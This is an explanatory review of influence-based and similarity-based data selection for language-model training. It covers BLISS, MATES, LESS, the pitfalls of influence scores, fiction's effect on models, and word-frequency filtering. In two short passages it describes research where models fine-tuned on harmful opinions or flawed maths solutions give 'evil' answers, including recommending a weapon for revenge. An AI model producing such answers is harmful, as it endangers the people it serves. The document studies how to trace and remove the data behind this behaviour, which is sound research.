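BLISS uses two small models. A score model gives each training text a weight, and a proxy model, which stands in for the large language model, trains on the weighted texts. BLISS then adjusts the score model to lower the proxy's loss on LAMBADA. An extra term in the proxy's loss keeps the proxy's predictions close to those of the large model, since texts that help one model may not help the other.

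The adjustment uses the influence formula. If $s_i$ is the influence score of text $i$ on the proxy's target loss and $\bar{s}$ is the weighted average over the batch, the update raises the score model's output for text $i$ in proportion to $s_i - \bar{s}$, so texts that help more than average gain weight. BLISS avoids inverting the Hessian by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the target gradient with three small steps of gradient descent.

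After 25 billion tokens, average accuracy with BLISS on the same nine tasks was 45.9% for a 410M model and 47.9% for a 1B model. These scores are 1.4 and 1.5 points above random selection, but only 0.2 and 0.4 points above MATES, which is too little to establish that BLISS is better than MATES. Still, the result suggests that the gain over random selection doesn't depend on an outside pretrained model.

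Hao and colleagues took the random-selection results from the *MATES* paper, so small differences in training or testing could have affected the comparison. When they retested the published 410M MATES model, its accuracy was 51.8% instead of the original 52.7% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The average over all nine tasks changed by only 0.1 points.

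They also trained a 2.8B model on the data they had selected for the 1B model. After 15 billion tokens, it reached 49.0%, compared with 47.6% for MATES. They didn't train an equivalent model entirely on random data, so this experiment can't show how much either method gained over random selection at that size. Both training runs began with a round of random data, and at the end of that round the MATES model was already 0.7 points ahead. This gap appeared before either model had trained on selected data, so it gives a hint of how large the noise is. It is about half the size of the published gains at 410M and 1B.

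A single unstable task can also account for most of a change in average accuracy. In a shorter experiment with 10 billion tokens, Hao and colleagues updated the score and proxy models together instead of nesting one inside the other. Average accuracy fell by about half a point, but roughly three quarters of the fall came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers note that BoolQ strongly affected their averages whichever target set they used.

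In the pretraining studies, selection by measured or predicted influence beat random selection by about one to two points, for models with between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and budgets of about 30 billion tokens. The results were fairly consistent across two pools and three methods, which makes the gain more credible than a single comparison would. However, the gain is small, and the models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

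### Targeted instruction tuning

Instruction tuning often has a narrower aim: to find examples in a large pool that are similar to a few examples of a target task. Earlier studies of this problem changed the similarity measure, the selection rule, the pool and the budget all at once, which made their results hard to compare. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) varied the similarity measure and the selection rule separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*.

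They compared three ways to measure the similarity between a training example and a target question:

- LESS compares gradients.
- RDS+, which comes from Ivison and colleagues (2025), compares the language model's internal activations, averaged over the text with more weight on later words.
- EMBED compares embeddings from a separate sentence encoder.

The pool contained about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, a mixture of instruction data. The main model was Llama 2 7B, and the researchers chose data separately for each of five tasks.

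| Task | Skill | Target examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 81 | 6,511 |
| Codex | Writing short programs | 16 | 148 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 8 | 1,319 |
| TyDiQA | Questions about a passage, in nine languages | 9 | 5,077 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 70 | 12,032 |

#### Gradient similarity and target loss

The first experiment tested whether training data closer to the target set give better results. For each similarity measure, Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool from nearest to farthest and divided it into ten equal groups. For each group, they fine-tuned a model on the top 500 examples and measured its loss on the target examples and its accuracy on the test.

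With LESS, target loss rose steadily as distance increased, and the nearest group gave the lowest loss on all five tasks. RDS+ and EMBED showed weak or inconsistent relationships. On BBH, the group farthest from the target by RDS+ gave the lowest loss of all ten, as did the farthest group by EMBED on MMLU-Pro. The relationship for LESS also held across ten subdivisions of the nearest group.

The similarity rankings lined up with the losses of models the researchers had actually trained, which is good evidence that gradient similarity predicts a real effect of training and isn't just an estimation artefact. But they measured the loss on the same target examples they had used to compute the similarities. For GSM8K, these were eight worked solutions, so a lower loss on them may not extend to the 1,319 test problems.

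#### Target loss and accuracy

Accuracy followed distance less reliably. With LESS, nearer groups tended to produce higher accuracy on four of the five tasks. But the nearest groups chosen by EMBED produced higher accuracy than those chosen by LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher target loss. Choosing between the two selections by target loss would therefore have favored the less accurate one on most tasks.

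A lower loss doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. The three measures also choose different kinds of text. When selecting 10,000 examples, LESS chose shorter ones than RDS+ and EMBED on every task, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped the other two as budgets grew. Within the nearest tenth of the pool, differences in accuracy were small even where LESS still predicted the loss, so many different selections seem to work about equally well once the data are fairly close to the target.

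The distance experiment doesn't appear to have included repeated runs, so the count of four tasks out of five could change with new seeds. The next experiment used three seeds for each selection and three draws for the random baseline. It fixed the selection rule and varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples. LESS had the lowest target loss on every task. It was also clearly the most accurate on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was the most accurate on GSM8K. On Codex, random selection did about as well as RDS+ at larger budgets.

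These results are more favourable to LESS than those of the distance experiment. They support the modest conclusion that selecting data by gradient similarity often improves accuracy, but that gradient similarity predicts target loss much better than it predicts accuracy.

#### Selection rules

The selection rule also affected the results. Nayak and colleagues mostly used round-robin selection, which goes through the target questions in turn and picks the most similar remaining example for each. The original LESS rule instead scores each example by its highest similarity to any target question and keeps the highest-scoring examples. When applied to the same LESS similarities, this rule consistently did worse than the others on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it may select examples suited to only some of the target questions, a milder version of the collapse on GSM8K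 that Su and colleagues found.

Round-robin selection worked best at small budgets. At larger ones, it tended to do worse than two methods that spread the selection more deliberately. One, based on optimal transport, gives each target question a fixed amount of weight and distributes it among training examples to minimize the total mismatch between questions and examples. The other gives less weight to examples in crowded parts of the pool, which reduces near-duplicates.

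### When the lead over random selection shrinks

#### Larger budgets

On most tasks, targeted selection had its largest advantage over random selection at budgets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples. At larger budgets, random selection often matched or beat popular methods. BIDS's lead over random selection also shrank as the budget grew.

Two effects probably contribute. First, a targeted method runs out of close matches. With eight GSM8K target questions, round-robin selection gives each question about 62 examples at a budget of 500 and 1,250 at a budget of 10,000, and the later examples resemble the question much less. Second, a larger random sample contains more useful examples by chance. If 1% of the pool is useful for a task, a random sample of 500 contains about five useful examples, and a sample of 10,000 contains about a hundred.

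Nayak and colleagues offer a mathematical account. They prove an upper bound on how much lower the test loss can be with the subset closest to the target set than with a random one. The main part of the bound that depends on the budget $B$ is proportional to

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions used to represent each example. This term does shrink as the budget grows, but LESS uses 8,192 dimensions. Going from 500 to 10,000 examples then reduces the term by less than 0.04%, which can't account for a visible change. The researchers point out that the data may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. With ten, the reduction would be 26%. The proof also shares the influence formula's unrealistic assumption that there is one best setting of the parameters.

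#### Different pools

The ranking of methods changed when Nayak and colleagues replaced Tulu V2 with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, programming and precise instructions. LESS still predicted target loss well, but RDS+ and EMBED now often matched or beat its accuracy on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS kept a consistent lead only on TyDiQA.

Random selection remained competitive at larger budgets, which the researchers attribute to the quality of both pools. Once most of the bad examples are gone, a score has less to improve. The pretraining results partly support this explanation. On the heavily filtered DCLM pool, choosing texts by educational quality gave no gain at 1.4 billion parameters. However, MATES still gained about 0.8 points there, so influence scores can still help on carefully filtered data.

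The composition of the pool may matter as much as its quality. TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages. If the pool contains few relevant examples, a random sample will mostly miss them, and a targeted method can improve more on random selection. This could explain why LESS kept its lead on TyDiQA when the pool changed, although the experiments didn't test this directly.

#### Stronger base models

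Nayak and colleagues repeated the Tulu V2 experiments with four newer models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. LESS with round-robin selection was still the best of the three similarity measures on most tasks. But for the heavily pretrained SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B, closeness to the target was a weaker predictor of accuracy on BBH and Codex.

Instruction tuning did not always improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B was more accurate before tuning than after it. The researchers suggest that the model had nothing useful left to learn from the pool about this task, or that test material had leaked into its original training data. In such a case, the better selection may just be the one that lowers accuracy least. Su and colleagues' GSM8K results did not rule this out either.

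#### Scores from another model

Nayak and colleagues also computed LESS similarities with smaller models, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the data these selected. At larger budgets, selections from smaller models beat Llama's own on three of the five tasks. Selections from two 135-million-parameter versions of SmolLM matched or beat random selection on all five.

This could save a lot of compute, since LESS has to compute gradients for the whole pool. It also suggests that much of these selections' usefulness isn't specific to one model. The small models may be selecting examples whose subject or format suits the task, which would help almost any model that still has something to learn from them.

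The choice of small model still matters. Although Pythia 160M is slightly larger than the two SmolLM models, its selections were no better than random on several tasks. More pretraining didn't consistently improve selections either. SmolLM2 135M was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and the original SmolLM on 600 billion, yet each gave better selections than the other on some tasks.

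## Why unrelated text can look harmful or helpful

Influence rankings often place text with no evident connection to the target near the top or bottom. These scores can be correct, so anyone who dismisses them may throw away useful data. But the formula also produces such scores for reasons that have little to do with what a model learns from the text.

### Scores that sum to zero

Suppose training has found the exact minimum of the average loss, with no penalty term added to it. The gradient of that average is then zero, so the gradients of the individual training examples cancel:

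$$\sum_z g_z = 0$$

For a given target, the influence formula multiplies every $g_z$ by the same quantities, so the scores cancel too:

$$\sum_z s(z) = g_{\text{target}}^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_z g_z = 0$$

If some training text scores as helpful, other text must score as harmful, however good it is. This doesn't depend on the Hessian, so gradient similarity has the same property at the minimum if the gradients aren't rescaled.

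A one-parameter model illustrates what the negative scores mean. Suppose the training data are 80 news reports, each with a value of 0, and 20 novels, each with a value of 1. With parameter $\theta$, the loss on a value $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, so the best fit is the mean, 0.2, and the Hessian is 1.

| Training text | Number | Gradient | Score for a target at 1 | Score for a target at 0 |
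|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report (0) | 80 | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Novel (1) | 20 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Sum over all 100 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each news report scores −0.16 when the target resembles the novels, and each novel scores the same when the target resembles the news. They score as harmful because the two kinds of text pull the same parameter in opposite directions, even though neither contains errors.

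If the model has separate parameters for news and novels, it fits the news at 0 and the novels at 1, so every gradient and every score is zero. If the values varied within each domain, a news report could still help or harm the prediction of other news, but its score for a novel would be zero because its gradient for the novels' parameter would be zero. The −0.16 therefore measures competition for a shared parameter. Large language models fall between these two cases because they can use context to tell domains apart but share many parameters across domains.

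Retraining would confirm the negative scores, so they aren't estimation artefacts. Removing one news report moves the fit to about 0.202 and lowers the loss on the target at 1 by 0.0016, as the formula predicts. Removing all 80 reports lowers that loss from 0.32 to zero, more than twice the 0.128 drop that their summed scores imply, but raises the loss on a news target from 0.02 to 0.5.

The sign of a score depends on the training mixture. Giving every example the same extra weight changes nothing, so a negative score means the target would benefit from a smaller share of that text and a larger share of everything else. The model may still have learned something useful from it. The size of a score also depends on the mixture. With 50 news reports and 50 novels, the fit would be 0.5, and a novel's score for the target at 1 would fall from 0.64 to 0.25.

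#### Accurate records with harmful scores

Koh and Liang created a mismatch of this kind deliberately. They used data on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to train a logistic regression model to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. After training on the remaining data, the model misclassified many children in the test set.

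For one of those children, picked at random, the four remaining children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted scored as very helpful, and the other three as very harmful. Influence was a good diagnostic tool here. The model's coefficients would not have been enough to single out the variable for being a child, because 14 of the 127 variables had larger coefficients.

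But the three harmful records were accurate. The predictions went wrong because 20 other records were missing, so the right response to the scores would be to collect more children's records. Deleting the lowest-scoring records would remove the only evidence that children are sometimes readmitted.

#### When the scores don't cancel

Pretraining doesn't meet the conditions for influence scores to sum to exactly zero. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many add a penalty on large parameters, so even at the minimum the training gradients would offset the penalty's gradient instead of summing to zero. Researchers also tend to score only a sample of the data. The scores may still nearly cancel late in training, but this isn't guaranteed.

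Fine-tuning can depart much further from the identity. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring for low-resource languages, most training examples had a positive average score on the validation data. The scores were gradient products without rescaling. This can happen whenever the training examples still share a direction in which the model could improve.

If the gradients are rescaled, the scores need not sum to zero, even at an exact minimum. In the one-parameter model, unit-length gradients are 1 for news and −1 for novels. For the target at 1, the 80 news reports then score −1 each and the 20 novels score 1 each, for a sum of −60. Sindlinger and colleagues scale both the training and target gradients to unit length. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence to study how language models learn grammar, divides only by the size of the training sentence's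 gradient. With either method, the share of a corpus that scores below zero is weak evidence of how much of it is harmful.

### Shared words and incidental content

A document can score high because it shares words or formatting with the target. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely influence follows word overlap. The study ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once by influence on the model's response and once by BM25, a keyword-search method.

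For OLMo2-1B, the top-100 lists from influence and word search shared 11% of their documents, compared with about 0.1% for two unrelated rankings. Using gradients alone, without curvature, reduced the overlap to 1%. The better approximation of influence agreed more with word search, which suggests that influence partly measures shared vocabulary and that the overlap isn't just an error in crude estimates.

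Most of the top documents still differed, and the overlap ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. For a prompt about opening locked doors, an irrelevant document about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by influence. The researchers ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so the top of their list also includes text that made the response less likely.

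Incidental content in the target can have the same effect as shared words. The loss on a long answer adds up the loss on every word, including words unrelated to the behaviour under study. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concept Influence* from a model they fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and harmful opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws.

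The researchers grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The groups with the most influence on the answer's loss concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When the researchers instead measured influence on the strength of an internal signal associated with "evil" behaviour, the top groups concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

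This comparison covers a single answer, and the first set of scores wasn't necessarily wrong, since text about legal terms may well have made the answer's legal phrases more likely. But the loss was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted to explain. Retraining on four fine-tuning datasets gives broader support for using the internal signal instead. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the harmful behaviour with both kinds of scores, but more when the scores came from the internal signal.

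The influence contrast can remove incidental content that the right and wrong answers share, but not words that appear only in the right one.

### Large gradients

An unscaled score grows with the length of the training gradient, so a document can rank high even if its gradient barely aligns with the target gradient. Ignoring curvature, the score is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the target gradient has length 1, a relevant document with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5, while an odd document with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.02 scores 1.

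Text that the model predicts badly tends to have large gradients. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which a small set of training examples scored high for many different test questions. These were often outliers, mislabelled examples or examples with a high loss.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether the top-ranked examples explain the target well. They fine-tuned three small language models and scored about 86,600 training examples for each of 1,000 test questions. For each question, they tried to reproduce the target gradient as a weighted average of the gradients of ten selected examples. On average, selections based on gradient scores did worse than simply estimating the target gradient as zero, and common ways of choosing the ten examples often did worse than choosing them at random.

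This failure is partly due to the test, which required the weights to be positive and sum to 1. A weighted average of ten very large gradients could easily be far too large, even if they all pointed in the right direction. The result is good evidence that the highest scores tend to go to examples with large gradients, but weaker evidence that those examples are irrelevant.

#### Scrambled text and unfamiliar text

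An example's influence on itself makes the role of gradient size explicit. If the target is the training example, the gradient product is

$$g_z^{\top} g_z = \lVert g_z\rVert^2$$

which is the squared length of its gradient. This self-influence is high when training on an example would change the model's prediction of that example a lot. Koh and Liang used a version with the Hessian to find labelling errors. They reversed the labels of 10% of a set of emails marked as spam or not, and checked the emails with the highest self-influence first. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest losses or checking at random.

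A text can be difficult for a model because it is gibberish or because it is sound writing on a subject the model rarely encountered, and a high self-influence score doesn't show which. In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) shuffled the words of 10,000 web texts in each of three languages, English, Hindi and Bengali. Average self-influence rose substantially in all three. It was also much higher for English text from an unfamiliar domain than for a random sample of English.

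Thakkar and colleagues then used self-influence to filter a multilingual web corpus. They pretrained one model on randomly chosen text, one without the highest-scoring text and one without the lowest-scoring text. After fine-tuning each model on English examples only, they tested it in many languages. The first three tests in the table involve answering questions, XNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and WikiAnn involves finding names. XNLI scores are percent accuracy, and the others are F1 scores.

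| Pretraining text | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDi QA | XNLI | WikiAnn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 | 70.0 | 41.4 |
| Highest self-influence removed | 73.4 | 62.0 | 51.6 | 71.2 | 44.6 |
| Lowest self-influence removed | 70.2 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 68.6 | 37.4 |

Removing the high-scoring text improved results on every test and removing the low-scoring text worsened them, so text with large gradients was less useful on average in this corpus. But web crawls contain a lot of broken text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing it from the effect of removing text on unfamiliar subjects. On a cleaner corpus, the same filter might mostly discard rare but useful material.

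Thakkar and colleagues' second method allows for both possibilities. It gives more weight to text with high self-influence early in pretraining, when a large gradient often means the model has something to learn, and less weight later, when noise is a more likely cause. For the smaller of their two models, the method raised scores on the same five tests by 0.1 to 3.9 points.

### Chance alignment

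With enough documents, some will match the target gradient by chance. LESS compares gradients in 8,192 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.011. Among 5 million random directions, the best match with a target would have a cosine of about 0.057. A document weakly related to the target, with a cosine of 0.05, would rank below that chance match. Real gradients aren't random directions, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a longer list of candidates puts more chance matches at the top.

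In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million documents by influence for each of their questions. The top document for one mathematical question had nothing to do with the prompt, which may be an example of unrelated text appearing influential. Influence was unusually concentrated at the top of that ranking, and they mention noise as a possible explanation.

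If an unrelated document's full gradient happens to align with that of a target question, another training step on the document will lower the loss on that question, though probably not on the same question in different words. If the gradients align only after projection into fewer dimensions, the score is an estimation artefact and the loss won't fall. Averaging over many target questions reduces both kinds of accidental match, because a document is unlikely to match all of them by chance.

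### The stage of training

Text on any subject can help a model that has barely begun to learn, because nearly all text teaches common words and grammar. The same effect appears in the one-parameter model if training started with $\theta$ at −1 and has reached −0.5, since the news reports at 0 and the novels at 1 both raise $\theta$. For a news target at 0, each news report scores 0.25 and each novel scores 0.75. The novels score higher because the model fits them worse, which makes their gradients larger.

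At the minimum, where $\theta$ is 0.2, each novel scores −0.16 for the same target. The novels haven't changed, and each score correctly predicts the effect of a little more training at the point where it was computed. TracIn sums scores over checkpoints, so it could rank unrelated text as helpful only because that text was useful early in training.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied how the contribution of different subjects changes over a full training run. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 checkpoints for each model, and covered 18 training runs with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Instead of choosing a target set, they measured how far each update moved the parameters towards their final values. If the parameters are at $\theta_t$, the update is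 $\Delta_t$ and the final parameters are $\theta_T$, the contribution is

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t-\Delta_t\rVert^2 = 2\Delta_t^{\top}(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

An update contributes more if it points towards the final parameters and less if it overshoots them. Each batch's contribution was divided among its examples.

In their main model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, about 0–1% of examples had negative contributions for most of the first 70,000 steps. The share rose to about 6% by step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end of training, at step 143,000. So for most of the first half of training, almost every text, whatever its subject, moved the model towards its final state. These contributions aren't influence scores and need not sum to zero, but they show how much useful movement different kinds of text can share.

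#### Literature early, science late

Nishida and colleagues compared subjects by sampling 100 examples from each of 26 domains at each stage and looking at the highest and lowest 5% of contributions. Early in training, literature was relatively prominent in the top 5%, while science and computing made up much of the bottom 5%. Later, science and computing became more common in the top 5%, and books and literature became more common in the bottom 5%. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds, although some changes came later in smaller models.

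This doesn't show that a model should read novels first and science afterwards, because the measure describes movement towards the end of one run, which might have ended somewhere better with different data. When the researchers used much earlier checkpoints as the endpoint, the rankings changed markedly. Distance between parameters also doesn't measure what a model can do. The early results are the least certain because the researchers estimated contributions from saved checkpoints. For the smallest model, the correlation between these estimates and exact values was about 0.6 early in training and about 0.95 late.

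The order also depended on having no target. When the researchers repeated the analysis with TracIn-style scores for four validation sets (literature, science, computing, and hobbies and leisure), the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. Early in training, text from the same domain as the validation set was strongly overrepresented among the highest scores, especially for science, but this faded later. When the validation set was literature or hobbies and leisure, science and computing text was overrepresented among the lowest scores early in training.

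So science text could look like a good or poor source, depending on the validation set and the checkpoint. Also, if nearly all scores are positive, as they can be early in training, the lowest-scoring 5% may be the least helpful text rather than harmful text.

Nishida and colleagues cite a related result from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), which did use a target set of mathematical text. General web text had higher values early in training than later, while scientific papers and code had disproportionately high values. One would expect this if a model has to learn ordinary language before it can benefit from specialised material.

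### Fiction and the choice of benchmark

Researchers can test whether a whole category of text is harmful by comparing models trained on different data, without relying on influence scores. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) ran such comparisons in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* to inform a possible scheme for paying Norwegian authors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion words, mostly without copyrighted books and newspapers. They then trained copies of it for another 10,000 steps on different collections of copyrighted text and tested them on 28 tasks.

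| Additional text | Average change from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average, but the model trained on it produced especially varied text, as measured by how little its output repeated itself. A payment scheme based on the average would charge novelists, while one based on variety would reward them.

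The −1.40% figure isn't a clean estimate of the harm from fiction. None of the nine continued runs used more of the original training data, so the effect of another 10,000 steps on that data is unknown. The model would also have repeated the fiction more often than the nonfiction in the same number of steps, because the fiction collection had 5.3 billion words and the nonfiction collection had 12.4 billion. The overall average combines several kinds of metric, which makes a change of one or two percent hard to interpret.

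The tests covered skills such as translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and world knowledge. de la Rosa and colleagues suggest adding tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language, where novels would be more likely to help. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) argues that the experiment does not show what fiction contributes to cultural interpretation, and proposes tasks based on literary scholarship. One of Karen Blixen's stories, for example, likens an elderly woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". A model would have to explain what the comparison adds to her portrayal and support its reading with evidence from the text.

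An average can hide gains even within a single test set. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. The researchers then hid words in Wikipedia articles that were in neither training set and had both models fill them in.

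The Wikipedia model was right 65% of the time and the mixed model 63%, so replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels reduced accuracy overall. But the mixed model was consistently better at about two dozen words, including "you", "could", "she", "know" and "want". Novels contain a lot of dialogue and characters wondering what to do, so they give the model more practice with these words. The mixed model was worse at some first names, such as Michelle and Ronnie, even though novels contain plenty of names.

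Because both models were trained on the same number of words, the comparison includes the effect of removing the Wikipedia text that the novels replaced. An influence score at the minimum is similar, since it measures the effect of adding more of one text and having less of everything else. A score for the novels based on average loss over Wikipedia would probably be negative, while a score based only on the word "you" would probably be positive. On novels that neither model had been trained on, the mixed model was right 66% of the time and the Wikipedia model 54%.

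### Useful text that looks unrelated

A training example can help by showing what the target isn't. Koh and Liang trained an image classifier to tell dogs from fish and found that some of the most helpful training images for classifying a picture of a clownfish were of dogs. The classifier had to separate the two classes, so a picture of a dog could improve the boundary between them. In a simpler classifier that relied on raw pixel similarity, fish images with pixels similar to the clownfish picture were mostly helpful, and dog images were mostly harmful.

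Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on school mathematics problems, half of which had mistakes in their solutions. This made the model's answers to unrelated questions more "evil", as rated by another language model, and removing the examples with the highest influence scores reduced the effect. A method that needs much less computation, which selects text that activates the model's internal signal for "evil", sometimes failed completely on this dataset, though it worked well when the harmful text was closer in subject to the test questions. Gradients can therefore reveal effects that would be missed by comparing the content of the texts.

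#### Procedures for reasoning

Ruis and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. They computed the influence of a sample of pretraining documents on two commercial language models' own worked answers. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

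For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer or its intermediate steps in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Lower-ranked documents did contain answers to many of the arithmetic steps, so a lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this result.

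The influential documents often showed how to solve the same type of problem with different numbers. For 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line, which a reader searching for the numbers in the question would have dismissed as unrelated.

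A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions in the same way. Other types of problem showed this correlation to a lesser degree, and factual questions mostly did not show it. To check whether similar wording caused the correlation, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared. The shared formatting of the reasoning steps probably accounts for some of the correlation between the original questions.

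The researchers couldn't remove the influential documents and retrain the models, so they didn't confirm that these documents taught the procedures. They tested the method on a smaller scale by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks. Removing the most influential examples and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy more than removing random examples or those chosen by gradient similarity. This makes the pretraining scores more credible, although fine-tuning on a small dataset is a much easier setting for influence scores. The sampled documents were only a small part of the pretraining data, so the sample may have missed rarer documents with more influence.

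StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often among the documents most helpful for reasoning as in a random sample, and other sources of code appeared about twice as often. Both were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful documents. Gradient size alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers had divided each document's score by the size of its gradient. Averaging the scores by source would cancel much of this influence, so someone pricing a collection of code that way could conclude that it hardly affects reasoning, even though it supplies many of the most helpful documents.

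## Testing whether a gain carries beyond the target benchmark

To distinguish a capability gain from a distribution-match gain, researchers can measure how closely the training data resemble the benchmark and estimate how much of the gain this resemblance might explain. They can also test the model on held-out tasks. For example, the lead on GSM8K partly carried over to ASDiv.

### Measuring resemblance by word frequencies

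Unigram cross-entropy (UCE) measures how closely a training corpus matches a benchmark in its word frequencies. If $Q(w)$ is the share of the benchmark's words that are $w$, and $P(w)$ is the same word's share of the corpus, then

$$\text{UCE} = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w) = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

UCE is the average of $-\log_2 P(w)$ over the benchmark's words, so it is higher when those words are rarer in the corpus. The lowest value any corpus could reach is $H(Q)$, the entropy of the benchmark's own word frequencies. The KL divergence is the amount by which UCE exceeds $H(Q)$, and it is zero only when the corpus and benchmark have identical word frequencies. Since $H(Q)$ differs between benchmarks, UCE values can be compared between two corpora on one benchmark, but not between two benchmarks for one corpus.

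Suppose a benchmark contains only two words, "cup" three quarters of the time and "court" one quarter. The last three columns are in bits.

| Corpus | "cup" | "court" | $H(Q)$ | KL | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 75% | 25% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Even | 50% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | 25% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.60 |

Kim and colleagues built their document filter on this measure. For each document, the filter calculates how removing that document from the corpus would change UCE. This leave-one-out effect is measured on word frequencies instead of a trained model, so it requires only counting. If the even corpus has 50 of each word, removing a document that consists of the word "court" ten times lowers UCE from 1.00 to 0.93, so the filter would discard that document early. Like top-k selection, the filter ranks every document once and ignores how the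 removals interact.

### Word frequencies and accuracy

Kim and colleagues first compared whole corpora. They trained 3.36-billion-parameter models from scratch on 60 billion tokens of C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational value. On all eight benchmarks they plotted, UCE and accuracy ranked the three corpora in the same order. A corpus's reputation for quality predicted accuracy less well. FineWeb-Edu beat C4 by 73.7% to 60.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but lost by 46.6% to 49.0% on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a description of an everyday activity continues. Almost every word in the benchmarks appeared in all three corpora, but at different frequencies. The corpora also differ in subject and style, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of word frequency.

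The filter experiment described earlier avoids this problem by keeping the source corpus fixed. Its seven target benchmarks cover science and everyday situations. The table gives average percent accuracy over three training seeds for the 1.34-billion-parameter models. The four other tasks are LAMBADA, BoolQ, SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and CommonsenseQA.

| Share of documents kept | DCLM: UCE | Seven targets | Four others | FineWeb-Edu: UCE | Seven targets | Four others |
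|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 11.25 | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 11.07 | 61.1 | 43.3 |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9 | 47.3 | 11.00 | 61.3 | 43.8 |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2 | 46.3 | 10.94 | 61.7 | 43.2 |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5 | 46.2 | 10.88 | 61.9 | 43.4 |

The slope of about 14 percentage points per bit comes from DCLM, where UCE and target accuracy have a correlation of −0.997. The filter improved the match by only 0.27 bits, so the gain was 3.6 points. On FineWeb-Edu the slope was about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the worst-matching fifth of the documents. The slope therefore depends on the corpus, and anyone applying it to a different one would need to check it first.

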